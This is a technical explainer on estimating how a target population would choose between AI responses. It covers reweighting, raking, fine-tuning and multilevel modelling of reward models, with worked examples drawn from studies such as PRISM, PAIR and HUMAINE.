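If the components were detail and warmth, the developer could estimate Target 2's two weights from 100 independent comparisons with standard errors of about 0.18 and 0.22. The predicted win probabilities would then have standard errors of 7, 6 and 5 percentage points on pairs A, B and C. With a single temperature, the predictions are off by 6, 20 and 22 points however many comparisons the developer collects, so fitting the two weights is better even with this small sample.

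The method depends on variation among the source raters, because the components come from disagreements between them. If every source rater weighted detail at 1 and warmth at 0.5, their choices would support only one component, the original reward, and refitting its weight would be the same as refitting a temperature. A low-rank model can therefore adapt to Target 2 only if some source raters already cared more than others about warmth. A developer who expects to serve several populations should recruit varied source raters and record who made each comparison.

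Low-rank adapters have a similar name but a different purpose. They fine-tune a neural network by adding the product of two thin matrices to each of its large weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 new parameters instead of 16.8 million. That saves memory, but a few hundred comparisons are still far too few to determine that many parameters without strong regularisation.

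#### Training on the target group's comparisons

*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* fine-tuned existing reward models separately for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico, using data from PRISM, whose raters live in many countries. No rater appeared in both the training and test sets, so the results apply to new people from the same country.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project from 58.6% to 62.1%. The change ranged from a gain of 9.3 percentage points in Mexico to a loss of 2.3 in South Africa. Some of the average gain may be unrelated to national tastes, because fine-tuning also adapted the model to PRISM's conversations. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed to fine-tune a model on the same amount of PRISM data from other countries.

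The paper also proposes a method that focuses on what is distinctive about a country. The method keeps only the comparisons in which the rater disagreed with the original reward model, about a third of the data, and gives less weight to strong disagreements. Its average accuracy was 62.7%, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came entirely from Mexico. Across the other six countries, it was on average 0.4 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

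Neither step is suitable for estimating win rates. If 88% of raters choose the first response in pair A, filtering discards their choices and keeps the other 12%, so the model learns that the first response always loses. In the experiment, filtering without the weights reduced accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The weighting distorts probabilities in the opposite direction. When the original model has a positive gap of $d$, a choice that agrees with it has a weight of 1 and a choice that disagrees has a weight of $e^{-d}$. If a share $f$ of target raters choose the first response, the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of

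$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} + d,$$

which is the target population's gap plus the source gap. On pair A, Target 1's gap of 1 would become 3, and the win probability would be 0.95 instead of 0.73. A developer who wants win rates should fine-tune on all the comparisons with equal weight and then fit a temperature on different target raters.

Fine-tuning can also use early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the target sample too closely. Xie and colleagues apply this to travel models by starting from an existing model's coefficients, updating them on new data and using the error on a separate validation set to decide when to stop. As with a penalty, the resulting model lies somewhere between the source model and one fitted only to the target. In their two case studies, early stopping gave more accurate predictions than the same updating method without it.

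#### Prompting a reward model to represent a group

Prompting needs no training comparisons from the target population. The developer adds a description of that population to the prompt and hopes that the reward model will score responses as its members would. Elle tested three versions with survey questions on social and political topics. One added a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third added a question about the person's background and its answer. Elle converted the model's rewards for the possible answers into probabilities and compared them with the group's actual answers.

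The changes were small, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the biography, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the question and answer. Most models matched the groups better without any of these prompts. The paper describes the effects as almost never statistically significant but also reports p-values below 0.001 for all three methods. Either way, the effects were too small to correct a substantial difference in tastes.

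This evidence has two limitations. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may follow such descriptions better. The conversion to probabilities also used the rewards at their original scale, so a prompt that widened or narrowed all the reward gaps could change the match without changing the order of the answers.

A developer can test a prompt describing the target raters by scoring every pair in the target sample with and without it, then entering both reward gaps in the logistic regression. If including the gap from the prompted model improves predictions for target raters outside the fitting sample, the description has added useful information about their tastes. The fitted coefficients give the weight for each gap.

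## Reweighting source raters to match the target population's demographics

A developer with no comparisons from the target population can't refit a temperature or a taste coefficient. But if the source data includes the raters' demographics, the developer can give more weight to groups that are underrepresented among the source raters relative to the target population. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey.

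The method needs source comparisons labelled by rater, each rater's characteristics, and the shares of those characteristics in the target population.

### Deriving the weights

A cell is a group of raters who share the same recorded characteristics, for example women aged 18 to 34 with a degree. Let $t_c$ be the share of the target population in cell $c$, and $m_c^T$ the win rate among those people. Everyone belongs to exactly one cell, so

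$$W_{\text{target}} = \sum_c t_c\, m_c^{T}.$$

The developer can look up $t_c$ but has only observed $m_c^S$, the win rate among source raters in the cell. If source and target raters in the same cell choose alike, then $m_c^T = m_c^S$. Writing $s_c$ for the cell's share of the source raters,

$$W_{\text{target}} = \sum_c t_c\, m_c^{S} = \sum_c s_c\,\frac{t_c}{s_c}\,m_c^{S}.$$

The last expression is an average over source raters, with each rater in cell $c$ given the importance weight $t_c/s_c$. Post-stratification, which averages the cell win rates using the target shares, gives the same result.

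The derivation assumes that source raters and people in the target population who share a cell choose alike on average. For example, 30-year-old graduates who rate responses for a living must pick the first response as often as 30-year-old graduates in the target population do. A difference in either tastes or consistency can break this assumption, and the source data can't show whether it holds. Every target cell must also contain source raters, or there is no $m_c^S$ to use. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a dissertation that applies ideas from causal inference to surveys, calls these two conditions exchangeability and positivity. Its third condition, composition, is that the sample has the same mix of people as the target population, which the weights are meant to achieve.

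Suppose 1,000 source raters each vote once on the same pair, and belong to two groups, X and Y.

| Group | Source raters | Source share | Target share | Weight | Prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 80% |
| Y | 200 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |

The unweighted win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. With the weights, it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. If group X made up less than 40% of the target population, the estimate would fall below one half. Reweighting can therefore reverse a preference, which rescaling by a temperature can't do.

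However, the reweighted estimate always lies between the lowest and highest cell win rates, here 30% and 80%. In the example with detail and warmth, all the source raters have the same tastes, so every cell has the same win rates and reweighting would not change the estimates. To reach Target 2's 38% on pair B, the source pool would need at least one cell in which 38% or fewer pick the first response.

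#### What the weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the weights sum to 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The standard error rises from 1.4 percentage points for the unweighted 70% to about 2.0 for the weighted 55%. The 2.0 is approximate because the effective sample size formula does not account for how votes differ between groups. Calculating the sampling error group by group gives 1.8.

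The effective sample size falls quickly as a group becomes scarcer among the source raters. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters came from group Y, instead of 200, each of them would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be 78.

### Choosing characteristics and finding their target shares

A characteristic is worth including in the weights if its distribution differs between the two populations and it is related to how people vote. If both groups in the example preferred the first response 70% of the time, weighting would leave the win rate at 70% but still cut the effective sample size to 640. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends using social science research to find characteristics that affect both who becomes an annotator and how they annotate.

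Raters can also be weighted on variables that aren't demographic. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) describes an earlier comparison of nine online samples, in which the sample with the lowest average bias was also weighted on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology. For a reward model, how often raters use a chatbot might matter more than their age.

The target population's demographic shares have to come from a source that records the same characteristics as the rater data, in the same categories. That source could be a census for the general public, a professional register for nurses, or account data for a product's users. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* lists such a reference survey among the assumptions behind this kind of correction.

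Official figures for one country can also disagree. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million artificial Korean profiles with official counts by sex, age group and province. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells' shares. The distance was 1.81 percentage points from the resident register of April 2026 and 0.56 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and the census figure excludes them, so a developer has to decide whether the target population includes them.

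If people in the same cell choose alike, changing the cells' shares can't move any win rate by more than the total variation distance between source and target. In the example, that distance is 30 points, so the developer knows before seeing any votes that no win rate will move by more than 30 points. The actual change was 15 points because the two groups' win rates differ by 50 points rather than 100.

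### Raking

Using more characteristics makes it more plausible that people in the same cell choose alike, but leaves fewer raters in each cell. Five characteristics with four categories each give 1,024 cells, more than the number of raters in the example. Merging categories helps, as do multilevel models, which use data from similar cells to improve the estimates for small ones.

The target's cell shares may also be unavailable. According to *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019), researchers rarely know the joint distribution of more than two or three characteristics. They usually know the margins, meaning the separate shares of each age group and each gender.

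Raking finds weights that match the target population's margins. Suppose 40% of the target population is younger and 60% older, and half are men. The source pool contains 600 younger and 400 older raters. The developer first multiplies the younger raters' weights by 400/600 and the older raters' by 600/400. The ages now match, but men make up 56.7% of the total weight. Multiplying men's weights by 0.88 and women's by 1.15 corrects the gender split but leaves the younger share slightly too low, at 38.9%. The developer then keeps alternating between age and gender adjustments. After two rounds, every margin in this example is within 0.1 percentage points of its target.

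| Cell | Source raters | Weighted number after raking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 400 | 241 | 0.60 |
| Younger women | 200 | 159 | 0.79 |
| Older men | 200 | 259 | 1.29 |
| Older women | 200 | 341 | 1.71 |

Raking preserves the source pool's association between characteristics. Among these source raters, the ratio of men to women is twice as high in the younger group as in the older one, both before and after raking. If that isn't true of the target population, the cell shares will be wrong even though every margin is right. The win rate will still be correct if the effects of age and gender are additive, because the average then depends only on the margins, but not if, for example, older women have tastes that neither older men nor younger women share.

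Song and Hong could weight by cell because none of their 204 cells was empty. Raking can proceed with an empty cell as long as each margin has some raters, but raters in other cells then stand in for the missing people. This substitution is a guess about how the missing people would vote, and it can't be detected from the final weights.

Pew Research Center compared raking with two more elaborate methods, matching and propensity weighting, using over 30,000 interviews from three online panels. Matching selects respondents who resemble the members of a reference sample. When 1,500 people were selected from 2,000, matching left an average bias one point higher than raking did. Matching did better than raking only when there were at least 3,500 people to choose from, and then by at most 0.3 points. Propensity weighting, which estimates each person's chance of being in the online sample, never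 did better than raking. Rater pools are often smaller than these samples, so raking is a sensible default.

### Prolific raters and extreme weights

The shares $s_c$ are fractions of people, but raters make different numbers of comparisons. Suppose each rater in group X makes 15 comparisons and each rater in group Y makes 40. Group Y then supplies 8,000 of the 20,000 comparisons. If the developer applied the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 to individual comparisons, group Y would have 73% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the estimated win rate would be 44% instead of 55%.

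To prevent this, the developer divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater made, so a comparison by rater $i$ counts $w_i/N_i$. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses the same adjustment to keep prolific annotators from dominating its measure of inconsistency, though the adjustment changed the averages by less than one point per category. But one hasty answer from a rater who then left counts as much as another rater's 40 comparisons combined. The developer could therefore set a minimum number of comparisons per rater, provided that raters who leave early don't have different tastes.

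Trimming caps the largest weights so that a few people can't dominate the result. Surveys trim at different stages. *Sample Design and Cross-sectional Weights for the Brazilian PCSVDF-Mulher Study* (2023), which describes a survey of intimate partner violence, trimmed the weights before raking to age, race and education. It then rescaled them to an average of 1, trimmed the outliers again and rescaled once more. When Pew Research Center combined several methods, it trimmed the intermediate weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles but did not trim the final ones. After the final weights are trimmed, the sample no longer matches the target shares exactly.

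In the example, capping group Y's weight at 2 raises the effective sample size from 640 to 728, but it also reduces the group's share of the total weight to 44% and moves the estimate from 55% to 57.8%. The cap lowers the standard error by only about 0.1 points and adds 2.8 points of bias. Trimming is therefore a poor choice when the large weights belong to an entire group with distinctive tastes. It makes more sense after raking on many characteristics, when an extreme weight may belong to one or two people with an unusual combination of them.

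### Weighting votes or weighting the training loss

If source raters have already voted on the pairs whose win rate the developer wants to know, the weighted average of their votes estimates that win rate without a reward model. But the raters in every demographic cell must have judged the same pairs, or random samples from the same set. If group X judged recipes and group Y judged tax questions, the weights would change the mix of questions as well as the mix of people.

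For pairs that nobody has judged, the developer has to train a new reward model on the source comparisons with a weighted loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{N_i}\sum_{j} \log\sigma(d_{ij}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the reward of the response that rater $i$ chose in comparison $j$ minus the reward of the one they rejected. On the pair with the 55% win rate, this loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, compared with 0.85 without weights.

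Reweighting can raise the win rate on some pairs and lower it on others. In a second pair, 30% of group X and 80% of group Y prefer the first response, so reweighting raises its win rate from 40% to 55% and changes the reward gap from −0.41 to 0.20. Weighted training can therefore correct for differences in taste without a list of attributes, as long as the demographic cells reflect those differences.

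The weights affect the trained model only where it cannot fit all the comparisons at once. If every pair has a single vote, a network large enough to memorise all the votes can bring the loss close to zero whatever the weights are. Early stopping or a regularisation penalty makes this less likely. The weights do nothing to prevent overconfidence, so the developer should also check the predicted probabilities against weighted votes from source raters outside the training set.

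### Replicating annotations in PAIR

Eckman and colleagues tested a simple form of weighted training called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies the labels of under-represented annotators instead of weighting the loss. In the example with groups X and Y, multiplying both weights by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so a developer would include each of group X's comparisons once and each of group Y's four times. The copies contain no new information, so a standard error that treated them as separate votes would be too small. All copies of a comparison also have to stay on the same side of any training-test split.

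Eckman and colleagues used 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally common types of person. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same margin. They created four sets of labels and trained a text classifier on each.

| Training labels | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
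| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

With the unbalanced labels, the classifier's probabilities were further from the true share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference between the types. Adjusting the labels kept the error close to that of the representative set. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, hardly differed among the four sets.

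This is expected from the design, because at the largest difference between types, the two unbalanced sets understate the share of "offensive" labels by about 10 and 15 points. That changes the majority label only on tweets that were already close to an even split.

PAIR did not improve the results for hate speech, which were unstable and based on only 16.7% of the labels. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. Their scoring method probably contributed too. When none of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech, type A's probability of applying that label stays at zero while type B's rises, so even the representative labels overstate the original share. A set with fewer type B labels can then look better calibrated by accident. This can't happen on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had labelled as hate speech, and on those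 tweets the adjusted and representative sets did similarly well, and both did better than the unbalanced ones.

In the simulation where PAIR succeeded with offensive language, each annotator's type was the only source of bias, so the within-cell assumption was true. The result shows that replication works under that assumption, but real annotators of the same age and education differ in many other ways.

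### The PRISM dataset

Few preference datasets record enough about their raters for this kind of weighting. The main exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants were English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. They first answered a survey about their background and values, and were then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial topic.

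In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of the 21 language models answered, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider labeled "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Researchers can pair responses from the same turn to make comparisons. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on such pairs from 1,113 raters and tested it on 278 others, and the model identified their preferred response 64% of the time.

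Nearly half of the participants live in the United States or the United Kingdom, where Kirk and colleagues recruited samples to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The match was imperfect, so they also selected subsets closer to the census. These subsets kept 243 of 283 eligible participants in the UK and 230 of 297 in the US, but some groups' shares were still off by as much as seven percentage points. One group, Asian women aged 45 to 54, had no participants, so no selection could represent it. Kirk and colleagues add that matching recorded characteristics more closely shrinks the sample, which makes it less representative on unrecorded characteristics.

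The makeup of the rater pool seemed to affect which models ranked highest. One model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues also found that samples of 100 people give noisy rankings, and PRISM has only about 100 raters in Africa. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so differences between groups partly reflect what they talked about, and weighting raters by demographics changes the mix of topics too. Because few pairs have votes from more than one person, PRISM is better suited to weighted training than to averaging votes.

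### Sortition-weighted training

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses PRISM to train language models on a rater pool that resembles the US adult population. It uses sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The lottery considers only panels that meet demographic quotas and makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

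The hard panel is a single draw from this lottery, and training uses only its members' comparisons. The soft panel keeps everyone and weights rater $i$ by $\pi_i$, the probability that the lottery would select them. If $L_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss and $k$ is the panel size, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{hard}}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = L_{\text{soft}},$$

so soft weighting gives the average of the hard-panel losses over all the panels that the lottery might draw. The $\pi_i$ act like raking weights, because they match margins and not cells. They also have a cap built in. No probability can exceed 1, so with 1,394 raters and a panel of 145, nobody can count more than 9.6 times as much as the average rater.

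The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could keep each category within 10% of its target share had 145 members. Only 56 of them were from PRISM's US sample, so using the panel means assuming that a British or Chilean rater with the right characteristics can stand in for an American one.

Sana and colleagues trained versions of the language model Llama on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They evaluated the models against a 75-clause constitution for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. They generated 40 questions per clause, and GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

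| Comparison | First model preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soft panel against all PRISM raters | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Hard panel against all PRISM raters | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's US census subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

The soft panel's advantage is small, and demographics may not explain all of it. Soft weighting also gave each rater equal influence regardless of how many comparisons they had made, whereas the baseline weighted every comparison equally.

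The hard panel's larger advantage is difficult to attribute to better representation, because the two methods optimise the same loss on average. All the models received the same number of training updates, so training went through the hard panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times but the full set of 57,750 about twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model with fewer updates and found the same ranking with smaller gaps, but training still went through each comparison about 12 times. The intervals also don't account for variation in which raters were drawn for the panel. A random panel of 145 raters without quotas would have helped separate these explanations, but the main comparison didn't include one.

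A later version for ICML 2026, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and calls the benefit "dataset-dependent". The hard panel was still best on PRISM, but the soft panel was more competitive when selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data.

A language model's ranking of answers against a constitution is very different from a win probability. Neither this work nor PAIR compared its predictions with the choices of real people from the target population, so the evidence that demographic weights improve win rates is indirect. The soft panel is the better starting point for estimating a win rate. On an evenly split pair, 145 raters with one vote each give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Discarding the other 1,249 raters makes sense only if there is reason to distrust their answers.

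## Modelling each group and averaging the results

Demographic weighting uses only the votes cast in each cell, so a cell with three raters contributes three heavily weighted votes and an empty cell contributes nothing. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MrP) fits one model to the votes of all raters, predicts a win probability for every cell, and averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the target population.

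### From group adjustments to a win rate

In a model for pairwise comparisons, every item $i$ has a shared score $\theta_i$. An item can be a single response or a whole language model. Each group $g$, such as people aged 55 and over, has an adjustment $u_{i,g}$ for how much more or less it likes the item than raters in general do. A cell belongs to one group on each axis, for example one age group and one ethnic group, and its gap between items 1 and 2 is

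$$d_c = (\theta_1-\theta_2) + \sum_{g \in c}(u_{1,g}-u_{2,g}).$$

The cell's win probability is $\sigma(d_c)$. With $t_c$ as the cell's share of the target population, the win rate is

$$W_{\text{target}} = \sum_c t_c\,\sigma(d_c).$$

The model is called "multilevel" because it treats the adjustments as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimates $\tau$ from the data. If the groups are much alike, the estimate of $\tau$ is small and the model shrinks every adjustment toward zero.

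The prediction for a cell of three older Asian raters therefore draws on all the older raters and all the Asian raters, not just those three. The model can also predict a cell that has no raters. This assumes that the effects of age and ethnicity are additive. Raking needs the same assumption to give the right win rate from margins alone.

Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, compared MrP with raking on a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, 46% of whom had kept their surname. Both methods adjusted for age, education, state and decade of marriage to estimate the share among all married women in the United States. MrP gave 29% and raking 26%. Some raking weights exceeded 30, and the standard error was 2.1 percentage points for raking against 1.6 for MrP, so raking would need about 70% more respondents to be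 as precise. But MrP left a substantial imbalance in the combination of education and decade of marriage, which raking happened to balance. MrP's estimate is therefore more stable, but it could still be further from the truth.

### What shrinkage costs small groups

The model's estimate for a group is a compromise between the group's own votes and the shared score. If the group's votes alone would give an adjustment with standard error $s$, the model keeps approximately the fraction

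$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

of that adjustment. Suppose 70% of raters overall prefer the first response, but only 30% of one group do, and $\tau = 0.8$.

| Raters in the group | Fraction of the adjustment kept | Predicted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

With 10 raters per group, shrinkage reduces the typical error in a group's gap from about 0.69 to 0.52, averaged over many groups. However, it makes predictions less accurate for a group with unusual tastes and few raters. If such a group's true win probability is 30%, the prediction from 10 raters is 17 points too high.

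The error adds less than one point to the overall win rate if the group makes up 5% of the target population, but more than eight if it makes up half. Groups that are rare among source raters and common in the target make a correction necessary, yet shrinkage pulls their estimates toward the tastes of everyone else. Recruiting more raters from these groups fixes this better than any choice of model.

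### HUMAINE

The largest application of this method to language models is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used to compare 28 models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, whose platform supplied the participants. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that self-selected voters on public sites are a poor substitute for a recruited sample, although others can check the analysis using the released dataset.

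The 23,404 participants came from 22 demographic strata in the US and the UK, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four particular qualities and overall. An algorithm chose pairs of models for which the outcome was hard to predict. The data contain 119,890 judgements, about five per participant. Because each participant made only about one comparison, the data can't show how consistently any one person chooses.

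#### A model with ties

Petrova and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties. If a participant's cell gives model A an advantage of $\eta$ over model B, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu.$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Among people who name a winner, the log odds of choosing A are $2\eta$, so an advantage of 1 on this scale corresponds to a reward gap of 2.

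The advantage is the difference between the models' shared scores plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Each axis has its own $\tau$, with a prior mean of 1/12. At that value, a typical cell's win probability on an evenly matched pair differs from the shared probability by about six percentage points. The data can raise $\tau$ if groups differ more than this.

#### Tastes and decisiveness by age

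Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

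Rank shifts can't be converted directly into win rates. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preferences, or sampling error, could move one of them several places. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why the shifts were about twice as large for age as for the other two axes.

Participants aged 55 and over also declared more ties on the overall question than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% against 9.7%). Tastes and decisiveness therefore seem to vary with age, so a developer whose target population is older than the source raters should expect both to change. However, a tie rate is only indirect evidence about the scale factor, because someone who often calls a tie might choose quite consistently if forced to pick.

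The age difference in tie rates also depended on the question. For task performance and reasoning, the tie rate rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, but for communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. A single scale factor per age group would not account for this difference between questions.

#### No separate scale for each group

HUMAINE's model has no scale factor for each group, and its tie parameter varies by question but not by group. Under the model, therefore, a group can only produce more ties if its members see the AI models as more evenly matched. Even if people aged 55 and over saw every pair as exactly even, the youngest participants who named a winner would have to split about 83–17 on a typical pair to explain the rise in ties with age. Such a split is unlikely when an algorithm selects close contests, so older participants probably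 need a bigger difference before they name a winner.

The model can fit a less consistent group by moving all of that group's scores toward the average. For a group with half the usual scale, this takes 28 separate adjustments, and shrinkage reduces each one. Adding a single scale factor $k_g$ for each group would replace these adjustments and handle populations like Target 1 more efficiently.

#### Are the effects additive?

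The 22 strata combine into 96 cells, 36 in the US and 60 in the UK. The model assumes that each cell's adjustment is the sum of its three group adjustments. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates, two axes at a time, and found that interactions (departures from additivity) accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates between cells.

The interactions are less serious than those percentages suggest. The cells had a median of 400 to 650 observations, and with 500 observations a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of 1.3 points. The average interaction in the US was between 0.4 and 1.0 points, which chance alone could produce. The largest, 8.5 points, was between politics and ethnicity in the UK, where one cell (Black supporters of Reform UK) had only 26 observations. The test is also a poor guide to which models raters prefer, because two cells can have the same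 tie rate and prefer opposite models.

#### From whole models to single responses

HUMAINE scores whole language models, each of which appeared in hundreds of comparisons. A single response may appear in only one, which is far too few to estimate its score in each group. A developer can instead let the taste coefficients vary by group:

$$\log\frac{P_g}{1-P_g} = k\,d + \sum_j (c_j + v_{gj})\,z_j,$$

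where $d$ is the reward model's gap, $z_j$ is the difference in attribute $j$, $c_j$ is the shared coefficient, and the model shrinks each group's deviation $v_{gj}$ toward zero. If older raters care more about warmth, this regression can apply what it learned from their comparisons to a response that nobody has rated. Like the earlier taste regression, it only covers the attributes on the list.

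### Why the average must be over probabilities

Suppose two groups each make up half of the target population. The first prefers response A with a probability of 0.95 and the second with a probability of 0.30. The share of people who prefer A is

$$\tfrac12(0.95 + 0.30) = 0.625.$$

The corresponding gaps are 2.94 and −0.85. Their average is 1.05, which the logistic function turns into 0.74, almost 12 points too high.

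The error arises because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. If the first group's probability rose from 0.95 to 0.99, four more in every hundred of its members would choose A, and the true win rate would rise to 0.645. The group's gap would rise from 2.94 to 4.60, and averaging the gaps would give a win rate of 0.87.

Averaging gaps can even pick the wrong winner. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a population in which 90% prefer the second response by a gap of 0.5, while 10% find the second response offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The first response wins 44% of the time, but the average gap is 0.6 in its favour, which would correspond to a win rate of 65%.

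Shirali and colleagues argue that a language model serving everyone should maximise the average reward, and in this case would give the first response. That is a reasonable way to protect a minority with a strong objection, but average reward doesn't measure how many people prefer the response. They also prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, because the same votes are compatible with many combinations of strong and weak preferences. Anonymous comparisons are enough to calculate the win rate among those who voted, since it is just the share of votes.

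For small differences between groups, the error is modest. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

$$W \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\text{Var}(d),$$

where $\bar d$ and $\text{Var}(d)$ are the mean and variance of the groups' gaps. The second derivative $\sigma''$ is never larger than 0.096 in absolute value. The error from averaging gaps therefore stays below about one percentage point as long as the standard deviation of the gaps is below about 0.45.

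HUMAINE averages on the gap scale. Its appendix defines a model's population score as

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \alpha\Bigl(\sum_a w_a u_{i,a} + \sum_e w_e u_{i,e} + \sum_p w_p u_{i,p}\Bigr),$$

where the $w$'s are census shares of each age, ethnic and political group, and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt3$ keeps the three adjustments together on the scale of one. Petrova and colleagues then compute win probabilities from these scores. The formula is convenient because additive adjustments need only the margins, whereas averaging probabilities needs the share of every cell. If $\tau$ is close to its prior mean, the shortcut changes a win probability by at most about 0.3 points. In a population as divided as the one in the 0.95 and 0.30 example, a developer couldn't use it.

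### One reward cannot describe a mixed population

Averaging the groups' probabilities also produces patterns that no single reward model can reproduce. On a Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3. Xing shows that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log odds add up in this way around every cycle of comparisons.

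In an example population, half the raters care only about detail and the other half care only about warmth. Response 1 is more detailed than response 2 and equally warm, so the first half prefers it by a gap of 3 and the second half is indifferent. Response 2 is warmer than response 3 and equally detailed, so the second half prefers it by a gap of 3 and the first half is indifferent. Response 1 is both more detailed and warmer than response 3, so everyone prefers it by a gap of 3.

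| Comparison | True win probability | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The first two probabilities correspond to gaps of 0.98 each. Their sum of 1.95 would give response 1 a win probability of 0.88 against response 3, but the true figure is 0.95. A single reward fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons is off by about four percentage points on each, and more data would not help. The error occurs even though the population has no cycle like the one Munos and colleagues constructed. Two groups with the same tastes but different scales cause a weaker version of it.

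#### What a single fitted reward measures

A reward fitted to such a population still ranks the responses. Shirali and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that with enough data it ranks them by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the training data. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included, even with unlimited data.

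To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated the answer options as the items. They inferred each political group's rewards from the options its members chose. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. They computed the comparisons from multiple-choice answers, so the 20% is not an estimate for chatbot responses. The groups gave very similar answers to many of the questions, which suggests a single reward would have been adequate for those.

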